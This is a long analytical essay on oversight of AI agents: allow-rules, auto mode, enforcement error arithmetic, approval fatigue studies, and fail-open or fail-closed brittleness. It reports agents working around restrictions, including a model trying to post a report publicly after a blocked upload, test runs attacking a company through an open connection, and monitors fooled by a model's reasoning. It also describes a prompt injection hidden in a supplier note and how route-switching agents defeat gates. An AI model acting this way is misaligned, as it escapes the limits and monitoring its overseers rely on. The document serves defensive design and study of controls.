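Sometimes a check covers the right route, but the people it is supposed to protect turn it off. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can run commands on the user's computer through the shell, a text interface for controlling the machine. In its manual mode, it asks the user before running them. Users can write allow-rules that let certain commands run without asking, click "don't ask again", or start the program in a mode that skips permission checks.

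Many agent actions are never checked. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users in June 2026 had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules are broad. Five per cent of users allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow any code in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Some 62 per cent of users had at some time used the mode that skips checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks.

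One click is enough to put a user among the 62 per cent, so that figure doesn't show that most users work without checks. The 25 per cent counts sessions, and a few heavy users could account for many of them. Neither figure separates sessions on a disposable virtual machine, where skipping the questions may be sensible, from sessions on a computer that holds customer data. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing the questions, so it had a reason to choose striking ones. Even so, a control that is off at the start of a quarter of sessions is a weak basis for a company's policy.

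Users write allow-rules because permission questions interrupt their work. Anthropic puts the number of questions at dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of a project. If a user gets 100 a day and spends 15 seconds on each, that takes 25 minutes, and the agent sits idle if a question comes up while the user is away from the screen. The user loses this time immediately, while the accident that a question might prevent is rare, and much of the damage may fall on someone else, such as the company or its customers. Since users approve nearly all of the requests anyway, an allow-rule seems to have no downside. Each rule stays in the settings until the user deletes it, so the share of users with such rules can keep rising without anyone becoming more careless.

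Whether this counts as a bypass depends on whose check it was. A programmer working alone on their own computer gives up only their own protection. The case is harder when an employee, tired of approving test runs that use Python, writes a rule that lets the agent run anything in Python. Weeks later, the agent writes a Python program that deletes a shared database. A check did run, because the software compared the command with the employee's rule and found a match. If the employee only meant to allow test runs, the rule has a specification error, and a narrower rule would fix it. But if the company's policy was that a person must look at every command affecting shared data, the check the company relied on never ran. Narrowing the rule would not solve the company's problem, because the employee could write another broad one. The company would do better to restrict the agent's database account,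 because the employee can't change that account's permissions from the agent's settings.

Anthropic responded by making the checks less disruptive. Since August, new Claude Code sessions for individual and team subscribers have started by default in auto mode, in which a separate AI model judges each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because constant questions were driving engineers to skip the checks entirely. Auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, but these apply again as soon as the user changes mode. If auto mode never approves a command, users can also leave the mode or run the command by hand. The June figures predate the change, so they don't show how many users have stayed in auto mode.

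A control that nobody can switch off may instead lead people to take their work elsewhere. An employee whose purchasing agent keeps holding orders could ask a different agent, on a private account, to place them with a company card. The approved agent would still work correctly, and its trace would show no violations. This resembles constraint laundering, except that a person passes on the work, and inheritance can't help because the private agent is not part of the company's system. SARC's simulation leaves out this possibility, since every order goes through the governed agent. If staff took one in ten of its roughly 27 forbidden orders elsewhere, nearly three would go through even with a perfect gate. A spending limit on the card would still stop them, because it applies to whoever uses the card.

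### How many forbidden orders remain

Besanson's simulation grouped bypass of the check with misconfigured rules and checks that are out of service, as enforcement failures. He also simulated checks that run but fail to recognise a forbidden order. He tried twelve combinations of the two error rates, with 50 runs for each.

The results follow from a simple formula. Let N be the number of forbidden orders that the agent attempts, p the chance that the check misses one and q the chance that enforcement fails. The software stops an order only if enforcement works and the check recognises it, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − q). The number that gets through is therefore

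N × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Without any prevention, an average of 26.8 forbidden orders went through per run, so N is about 26.8. With 10 per cent missed and 5 per cent enforcement failure, the formula gives 26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = 26.8 × 0.145, or about 3.9. The simulation gave 3.66, with a margin of error of 0.59. The other combinations fit just as well:

| Missed by the check | Enforcement failure | Forbidden orders executed (simulation) | Formula |
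|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 5% | 1.20 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 0% | 1.32 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 5% | 2.50 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0% | 2.52 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 5% | 3.66 | 3.9 |

Besanson draws a stronger conclusion from these numbers, that under SARC the leftover violations grow with errors in the enforcement system and not with the opportunities for violation. The simulation showed that errors matter, but it can't show that opportunities don't, because every run drew its orders from the same distribution and N stayed at about 27.

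According to the formula, the number of opportunities, N, matters just as much. If the company's business grew tenfold and N rose to 268, the same error rates would let through about 39 forbidden orders, more than the 26.8 that went through with no prevention when the company was smaller. The proportion let through would stay at 14.5 per cent. The number of opportunities stops mattering only when both error rates are zero, because the formula then gives zero for any N. Besanson comes closer to this in his caveat about the zero result, where he writes that once errors are present, violations no longer depend on the opportunity rate "alone".

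On Besanson's account, a company reduces leftover violations by improving the checks, and telling the model about the rules mainly saves time. Under the formula, however, halving the number of forbidden orders the agent attempts also halves the number that get through. Training and prompts that make the agent less likely to attempt forbidden orders are therefore part of the protection, though the company can't rely on them alone.

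#### An agent that keeps trying

Even the formula gives an optimistic result for real agents. Besanson's simulated agent submits each order once, at a random size, and a refusal doesn't affect what it does next. An agent built on a language model receives the refusal as text and continues with its task. Most of the behaviour that Anthropic disclosed in October was "persistence", the company's term for working around a restriction instead of stopping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

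If each try has an independent 14.5 per cent chance of getting through, an agent that tries five times to make the same forbidden purchase has about a 54 per cent chance (1 − 0.855⁵) of succeeding at least once. With ten tries, the chance is about 79 per cent.

Independence between attempts is also a poor assumption, although the dependence does not always help the agent. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same order every time, so repeating a blocked order achieves nothing. The agent has to change something, such as the tool, to get through. The average failure rate is misleading here, because a 5 per cent rate could mean either that the gate fails at random on one order in twenty or that one route in twenty has no gate. An agent that picks routes at random would do equally well in both cases. An agent that switches routes after each refusal will eventually reach the open one, and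 if it remembers what worked, it can use that route from then on. Nearly all of the 26.8 forbidden orders could then go through, as if there were no gate. This can happen without any intention to evade the rule, as long as the agent treats a refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task.

Anthropic's test incidents had this pattern. The open connection was a fixed feature of particular exercises, and four separate runs of one exercise all led to attacks on the same company.

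### Several layers, and layers out of reach

Defenders of built-in controls can answer that nobody should rely on a single check. Besanson expects the error rates to fall with ordinary software practices, including testing the checks, monitoring whether they are running, and adding redundant enforcement points. In theory, if a second check also lets through 14.5 per cent and fails independently of the first, about 2 per cent (0.145 × 0.145) would pass both. That would leave about 0.6 forbidden orders per 1,000, compared with 3.9 with one check.

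Whether checks fail independently depends on what they look at. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had disclosed in July and found that new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. The cyberattack filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have stopped all three incidents, and the classifier behind auto mode would have stopped two. But a set of monitors that read transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. They accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation, so they failed for the same reason as the agent they were watching. A network filter that compares addresses with a list would not have made that mistake, because it doesn't read the reasoning. Anthropic already knew about these cases, so the results are weak evidence of how the safeguards would do on an unfamiliar one.

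The other part of the response is to put the decisive control where the agent can't alter it. Anthropic now asks that cyber tests run with no outside connection except to the model itself, and that the access keys stay outside the test environment. It has also set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which closes even routes that nobody thought of until someone opens them. The purchasing company could do something similar by paying only invoices that match an approved order in its purchasing system. The emailed order for 62,000 euros would still go out, but the company would discover it before paying.

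A default block works well against routes that no check covers, but less well against gaps that people create. It also closes routes that staff legitimately need, so they ask for exceptions, and every exception is a new route for someone to inspect. The sealed test environment was itself supposed to be an outer layer, but the people responsible for it, not a model, had left it open. Neither side knew that the other had not closed it.

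A classifier now monitors Anthropic's tests for unexpected internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Testing partners also have to confirm that an exercise can be solved because, as Anthropic notes, agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. Without adding a check, this precaution reduces N, the number of times an agent has a reason to look for a way around one.

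## When human approval stops working

Some checks leave the final decision to a person. When the purchasing agent tries to place an order for 62,000 euros, the gate establishes only that the order is large, and a manager decides whether the company should place it. The control therefore depends on how many cases the manager can review and how often they make mistakes. Besanson's simulation models review capacity but not reviewer errors, since it counts a first-time supplier as reviewed once the case has gone to a person.

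Approval can fail because the decision comes too late or because the approver stops weighing the requests. Under SARC, the software refuses an order that waits too long for approval, so delay blocks good orders along with bad ones, while an approver who clicks "approve" without reading lets both through.

### Decisions that come too late

Besanson treats the approvers as a queue. Cases arrive at random, λ of them per hour on average. Each of c reviewers can finish μ cases per hour, and a case that finds everyone busy has to wait. The mean wait before a reviewer picks up a case is

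W = P / (cμ − λ)

where P is the probability that a new case has to wait at all, and cμ − λ is the reviewers' spare capacity. Utilisation, written ρ, is λ/(cμ), the share of the reviewers' time that cases take up.

The simulated company has two reviewers who need six minutes per case on average, so together they can finish 20 cases an hour. With two reviewers, P equals 2ρ²/(1 + ρ), and the formula reduces to

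W = 6ρ² / (1 − ρ²) minutes

| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 (the simulation) | 42% | 1.3 minutes |
| 12 | 60% | 3.4 minutes |
| 15.8 | 79% | 10 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 26 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 56 minutes |

The mean wait for review reaches ten minutes, the reversibility window for large orders, while the reviewers are still free for a fifth of their time. If the company doubled its orders, 16.8 cases an hour would arrive and the mean wait would rise from 1.3 to 14 minutes. Adding a third reviewer would then cut it to 1.4 minutes.

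Prioritizing cases would also help. Of the 160 cases SARC sends to people per 1,000 orders, about 134 are reviews of first-time suppliers, which can wait four hours. If the router put large orders first, they would rarely wait long, even on a busy day.

Besanson compares only the wait for a reviewer with the ten-minute window, but the review itself also takes time. His model assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution with an average of six minutes, so about 19 per cent of reviews take longer than ten minutes. Even if a manager were always free, the software would refuse nearly one large order in five before the manager had finished reviewing it. With the waits at 8.4 cases an hour, it would refuse about a quarter. The company could stop the clock when a manager opens the case, but decisions made after ten minutes would still cost more if that is really when the cost starts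 to rise.

Besanson suggests hiring reviewers, blocking a class of actions outright, flagging cases earlier, or telling the agent the rules so that it makes fewer requests that need human review. Flagging cases earlier gains time but, he notes, sends more of them into the queue. He expects that halving the agent's requests can help an overloaded queue more than adding staff. At 18 cases an hour, the two work about equally well, with a mean wait of 1.5 minutes after halving the requests and 1.8 minutes with a third reviewer. But the agent may avoid some requests by splitting large purchases into small ones.

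Human approval works only if the software can hold an action while people decide. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) warns that agents move fast and can act in many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread through a workflow. A person who learns only afterwards that an agent deleted a file or sent an email can no longer prevent it.

A short queue is not evidence of good decisions. Suppose 18 cases arrive each hour and the two reviewers start spending two minutes on each case instead of six. Utilisation falls to 30 per cent and the mean wait to about 12 seconds. Both figures look excellent, but they would also improve if the reviewers stopped reading the cases.

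### Approvers who stop judging

The largest experiment on this question is one Anthropic published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

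The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, the automatic check, blocked 937 of the same set, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than auto mode alone.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 per cent early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. Approval fatigue, the usual name for this decline, explains only part of the testers' failure to block dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

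Anthropic also had a commercial interest in this result. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. The researchers chose the commands, and auto mode is built to recognise obviously destructive ones. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The experiment is good evidence that people doing another task will approve a dangerous request, but 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how often a manager would miss a bad order.

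Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that they approve carelessly, because they could be refusing exactly the 3 per cent of commands that deserve it. The stronger evidence is that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so the same people do push back when they have something to judge. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, though, and nobody has shown that they would spot a danger in one.

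### What independent experiments found

Approval prompts often omit information the approver needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look ordinary, so even an attentive person would approve the request.

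In one study, 80 volunteers each used one of four versions of an approval screen, with 20 people per version. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a plain prompt, people approved 55 per cent of the forbidden requests. Adding the exact details of the call reduced this to 43 per cent, and adding the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33 per cent. The last version presented the same facts as the log in a single statement of what the action would do, and people approved 24 per cent. The groups were too small to rely on the difference between the log and the statement. The benefit of showing more information is clearer, but it slowed people down and made them approve fewer legitimate requests. With the statement, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the plain prompt, and approval of legitimate requests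 fell from 92 to 86 per cent.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 per cent of these seven. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten. That group stopped 53.9 per cent, so answering fewer questions did not make people more careful.

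Another group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group stopped only about 40 per cent of unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most requests. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at the prompt. Yan cannot explain why they approved more than the other groups did. The groups were not fully comparable, because Yan assigned the last recruits only to this one. Some approvals were sensible, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone did.

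| Experiment | How common bad requests were | Share of them that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, command prompts | One per session, among dozens of prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, statement of the effect | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People did worst where bad requests were rarest and where they had other work to do. The experiments differ in too many ways to prove that these conditions were the cause. But Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk once violations are rare, as they are in most companies.

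In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was similar, at 61 per cent, among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 per cent) than those who did not (43 per cent), and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports and did not measure how many harmful actions were approved.

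*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user was asked for approval but could not tell from the prompt what would happen, for example when it requested permission to run a setup script without showing the script's contents. Some reports involved both problems. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they cannot be used to measure how often approval prevented it.

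### What hospitals learned about alerts

Hospitals have struggled with ignored warnings for decades. Prescribing software may warn a doctor of an allergy or a clash with another medicine. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a hospital where doctors overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions, and most earlier studies found similar rates. Many overrides are justified, and a doctor who overrides a warning is sticking to their own decision, whereas a manager who clicks through an agent's request accepts somebody else's. But frequent, mostly useless interruptions have a similar effect on both.

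Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, investigated what causes alert fatigue. They used three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians in and around New York, covering more than a million reminders about recommended care. One theory was overload, in which people have too much information to sort useful alerts from useless ones. Another was desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

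The records fitted overload better. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. If that holds over a wider range, three extra reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level (0.7³ = 0.34). Acceptance was also lower when reminders were repeated for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. The study was observational, so clinicians with many reminders may have differed in other ways, but it suggests removing useless questions before redesigning the screen.

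*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose doctors were getting an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The hospital chose more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75 per cent, and acceptance improved. However, acceptance would have risen even if nobody had paid more attention, because the remaining alerts were better.

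### Every step, the plan, or no person

People who want a manager to see every risky step can point to Yan's experiment, where that arrangement stopped the most unrequested actions. They can also respond to the poor results elsewhere by improving the approval prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing whether an action can be undone, and Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports showing the user's original instruction. But answering 100 prompts a day at 33 seconds each takes 55 minutes, and nobody has shown that people would still take 33 seconds after a month. The approver may also be held responsible for a decision they had little chance of getting right.

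Another approach is for the agent to ask for approval rarely, and for whole plans instead of single steps. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, which is far less than asking about every command. A plan can also show what a single step hides. A manager who sees "buy machine parts for 60,000 euros in two orders" knows the total, although neither order alone would need their approval. The drawback is that nobody is watching when the agent departs from the plan. In the invoice example, the plan was faultless, and the hidden note changed the agent's course only later. Approving plans therefore requires software that compares each action with the plan, and that software can also make mistakes.

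The remaining option is to replace the approver with an automatic check. Besides its experiment, Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent under auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users in each group. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, proposes studying what influences users' permission decisions and building those factors into a machine-learning system. But *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than what people want. A system trained on such approvals would learn to approve requests that people may not want.

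Automatic checks make mistakes, and they can't use information they weren't given. A manager who approves an order for 62,000 euros is also deciding whether the company wants to spend the money, and a check for dangerous commands can't decide that. Anthropic's auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

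Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software settle the clear cases and sending people only the ones it cannot decide. People would then have fewer requests to review, and a larger share of those would be bad. In Yan's experiment, however, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to a person, and people approved 46 per cent of them. Blocking everything the software flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven actions the user needed.

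### What "effective" could mean

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people in charge to refuse or reverse a system's output, understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Because these requirements concern what people are able to do, a manager who could refuse any order but approves them all might satisfy the wording without overseeing anything.

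The article says that oversight should match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and it does not generally require approval of each action. For remote biometric identification, it forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for areas such as policing. Since legislators apparently required approval of every decision where they wanted it, approving plans and being able to stop the agent could be enough for many systems. An automatic check with no person responsible for overseeing the system would not be enough, because the article calls for oversight by "natural persons".

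Besanson reads "effective" as a matter of capacity, so that a system fails the test if people cannot answer within the reversibility window. That can be measured, and it is a sensible minimum, but a rubber stamp would pass it easily. The formula for forbidden orders, with p for those the check misses and q for failed enforcement, has no term for the approver either. If the approver refuses a share h of the bad orders that arrive, the share stopped is

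(1 − p)(1 − q)h

If the software error rates p and q are 10 and 5 per cent, 85.5 per cent of bad orders reach a manager. If the manager refuses half of those, the company stops about 43 per cent of all bad orders. Halving both error rates raises that share only to 46 per cent, while a manager who refuses three quarters at the original error rates raises it to 64 per cent.

A company could estimate h as Anthropic did, by planting requests that the approver should refuse. One planted case for every 50 real ones would add about three cases, or 20 minutes of work, per 1,000 orders. It would also make bad requests more common, which might keep managers more alert. Article 14 does not mention such a test, and the European Commission has yet to publish its guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover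 only which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, putting a person in the process does not take a system out of that class under the draft. Planted cases measure only whether managers catch the kinds of mistake that the company has thought to plant.

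## Brittleness

A control is brittle if a small fault or change causes a large loss of protection or service. An error rate does not measure brittleness, because it counts mistakes regardless of whether they cluster. Suppose one purchasing gate wrongly refuses one order in a hundred, scattered across the year. Another works perfectly except for three and a half days, when a fault makes it refuse everything. Both wrongly refuse about 1 per cent of orders. The first gate's refusals mean an occasional phone call for a buyer, but the second gate's fault stops all purchasing until someone repairs it.

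How far the damage spreads depends on what else relies on the check. That may be the rest of a long task, the agent's ability to act at all, or other agents that use the same service.

### Wrong blocks on a long task

Making a check stricter replaces missed violations with wrong blocks. Besanson treats the choice as a cost to minimise. For a strictness setting θ,

expected cost = κ₁b(θ) + κ₂m(θ) + κ₃e(θ)

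where b is the share of all actions that the check wrongly blocks, m the share that are violations it lets through, and e the share it sends to a person. Each κ is the cost of one such event. In his example, a wrong block costs 1 unit, a missed violation 100 and an escalation 5. Raising wrong blocks from 1 to 5 per cent of actions then costs 4 units per 100 actions. Leaving escalations aside, the stricter setting pays for itself if it prevents more than one miss in every 2,500 actions.

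The permission check behind Claude Code's auto mode makes this trade in a working product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged and can overrule it.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
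|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Seventeen per cent of 52 actions is about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The direction of the trade-off is still clear in both test sets.

The slower stage is worth having only if harmful actions are rare. With Besanson's costs, it saves 0.081 units on each harmless action and adds 10.4 units of expected damage on each harmful one, so it is worthwhile when fewer than about one action in 130 is harmful. If a miss costs 10,000 units instead of 100, the threshold falls to one in 13,000. Besanson advises erring towards blocking on hard rules, which amounts to setting κ₂, the cost of a miss, so high that no saving can outweigh it.

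The formula gives every wrong block the same weight, which is reasonable only if a wrong block doesn't cause the work around it to fail. Over a long task, a wrong block becomes likely even at a low error rate. If each of 200 checked actions has an independent 0.4 per cent chance of a wrong block, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. With the fast filter alone, a wrong block would be more likely than not within eight actions.

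Whether a wrong block matters depends on what the software does next. In Besanson's pseudocode, an action that breaks a hard rule ends the agent's run, and so does an approval request that nobody answers in time. Only a manager's explicit refusal sends the agent back to planning. If hard rules wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of actions, an agent that needed 200 actions per run would fail to finish more than half its runs. Besanson's purchasing rules compare recorded values, so they should err less often than a model does, but they can still err when the records are out of date. His sample specification accepts supplier records up to 24 hours old, so a supplier that passed its identity check that morning could still count as unverified, and its order would end the run.

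After Anthropic's check refuses an action, the agent can continue, with instructions to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. If 0.4 per cent of actions are wrongly blocked, a task of 200 actions has an average of 0.8 wrong blocks, or less than one retry. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 reached beyond the agent's restricted workspace and went to the reviewing model. The reviewing model refused seven of them. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

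This addresses most of the worry about compounding. However, the recovery figures include correct refusals, after which an agent can often do something milder. After a wrong refusal, the agent may have no acceptable alternative, because it was already doing what the user wanted.

Wrong blocks are also unlikely to be independent. If they were, auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row would wrongly stop about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 actions. But if the check misjudges the one step the task requires, the agent may propose that step three times in slightly different forms and reach the limit within a minute. If no user is there to take over, the software ends the process.

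An agent's retries can weaken protection. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it continue with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

### When the check itself stops working

A check can also crash, lose its connection or run out of staff. A fail-closed system then blocks every action that needs the check, and a fail-open system allows them all.

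Suppose the purchasing company's gate is down while the agent tries to place 100 of the simulation's orders, of which about 2.7 exceed 50,000 euros. If the gate fails open, those large orders go out without a manager's approval. If it fails closed, it blocks all 100, including about 97 that were below the limit. Failing closed costs less if an unapproved large order costs more than about 36 blocked ones, and in Besanson's example the ratio is 100. But the simulation counts every unapproved large order as a violation, including those that a manager would have approved. If managers would refuse only one in three, the break-even ratio rises to about 110, which is above Besanson's 100, so failing open costs slightly less.

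That calculation assumes the outage is accidental. If a check fails open, anyone who can crash it can bypass it, which is a good reason to avoid failing open where someone may be trying to get past the check.

Besanson requires approvals to fail closed, because otherwise an overloaded review team would mean no review at all. In his sample specification, one person, working weekdays from nine to five, reviews all orders from first-time suppliers, and the software refuses any order that waits longer than four hours. If that person is ill for a day, the software refuses every such order, and these make up 13.5 per cent of all orders in the simulation. It also refuses an order from a new supplier on a Friday evening, because the four hours run out before Monday morning.

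Auto mode blocks an action when the checking model can't give an answer. Anthropic's list of error messages includes one for when auto mode "could not evaluate" an action and is "blocking it for safety". According to Anthropic's documentation, a session without access to auto mode starts in manual mode, where the user approves actions. Work can continue, but people then make the decisions, and they often approve dangerous requests.

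A company can limit the damage by choosing, for each kind of action, what happens during an outage. Auto mode never sends file searches or edits inside the user's project to the checking model, so they still work when that model is down. The purchasing agent could likewise keep looking up suppliers while its ordering tool rejects new orders.

SARC requires every action to pass through its enforcement points, which makes the choice between failing open and failing closed more important. Under a fail-closed rule, the agent stops whenever a check is down, so it can't be more available than its checks. A gate that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If the agent needed responses from four components that were each this reliable and failed independently, it would be down for about 35 hours a year.

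#### Two outages

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where malicious programs can't easily switch it off. The update made that part read data that wasn't there, which crashed all of Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost service. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again whenever they started, so staff had to repair them by hand.

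Falcon ran in the kernel, which made it hard to evade but also meant that its crash took down the whole computer. Nobody had decided that computers should stop working if Falcon did. A fail-open rule could not have helped, because the system that would have applied it had crashed too. An agent's checks should therefore run where a crash can't take other things down, for instance in a separate service that the ordering tool consults.

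A check that runs as a separate service can still bring down everything that depends on it. Google Cloud's Service Control component checks requests to Google's services, including whether the caller is authorised and within its quota. On 12 June 2025, a policy record with blank fields made the component crash. Google ran separate copies in each region, but the record reached all of them within seconds, and services failed around the world for hours. Google committed in its incident report to restructuring the component so that requests would go through if a check malfunctioned. That is sensible for a quota, where a short lapse does little harm, but a purchasing company would probably not want the same for its ban on sanctioned suppliers.

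### Agents that fail together

Google's regional copies failed together because they shared a policy record. Agents can share a checking service, a rule set, a directory or an underlying model, even if they belong to unrelated companies. If 100 companies each run their own gate, and each gate is out of service 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then on average one company is without a gate, and more than five are without one only about 0.05 per cent of the time. If all 100 use the same gate, the average stays the same, but all of them are without it 1 per cent of the time. Suppliers and regulators can cope with one company's outage far more easily than with a hundred at once.

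An agent registry is a directory that records which agents exist, who answers for them and what they may do. The purchasing agent's software might look up an unfamiliar agent there before accepting a job from it. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs and concluded that centralised registries are simpler to run but create single points of failure. The comparison is based on the designs and includes no measurements of outages, and some of the researchers are building two of the decentralised alternatives.

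Users can keep working through a registry outage if they have copies of its entries. Applications that use the registry for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, store entries locally, so they don't need the central service for each lookup. But an old copy may still list an agent whose permission has been withdrawn. The NANDA Index, a decentralised design, limits this problem by using credentials that often expire in under five minutes. If the issuer goes down, a withdrawn permission can still work until its credential expires, but a longer outage also leaves legitimate agents without valid credentials.

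Shared models may be harder to replace than shared directories. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects agents in very different jobs to run on a handful of base models, because the leading models outperform the rest. Quirks of one model would then reappear in every agent that uses it. Kolt worries that this would make the output of agents that write and interpret law brittle and prone to bias. The same reasoning applies to purchasing. If a model misreads a common phrase in supplier contracts, every company whose agent runs on that model may make the same mistake in the same week, and the companies won't discover it by comparing their interpretations.

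When users share a safeguard, a repair to it also reaches all of them. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode and then strengthened it. Auto mode's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent, and users benefited without doing anything. If hundreds of companies had used their own checks instead, each would have had to find and fix the weakness itself.

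### Should one model check another?

Besanson objects to checks that call another model, since they add delay and are unpredictable. If a check needs judgement about language, he wants developers to distil that judgement beforehand into a classifier or rule that always gives the same answer to the same input.

Auto mode largely avoids the delay, because most actions pass the fast filter and never reach the slower stage. It is still unpredictable. Trębacz and colleagues concede that OpenAI's version gives up determinism for expressiveness, and they don't expect such systems ever to provide deterministic guarantees. They defend it by its results. The reviewing model refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic overreaching actions, and Anthropic's check did far better than the human testers at stopping dangerous commands. A fixed rule can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't easily determine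 whether an action is what the user asked for.

Shared error matters more here than unpredictability. A check that misses one harmful action in ten at random still catches nine in ten of the agent's harmful mistakes. A fixed classifier is repeatable, but if developers distilled it from the model that runs the agent, it may approve actions that the agent wrongly considers harmless. Besanson's remedy makes the check consistent, but it doesn't make the check's mistakes independent of the agent's.

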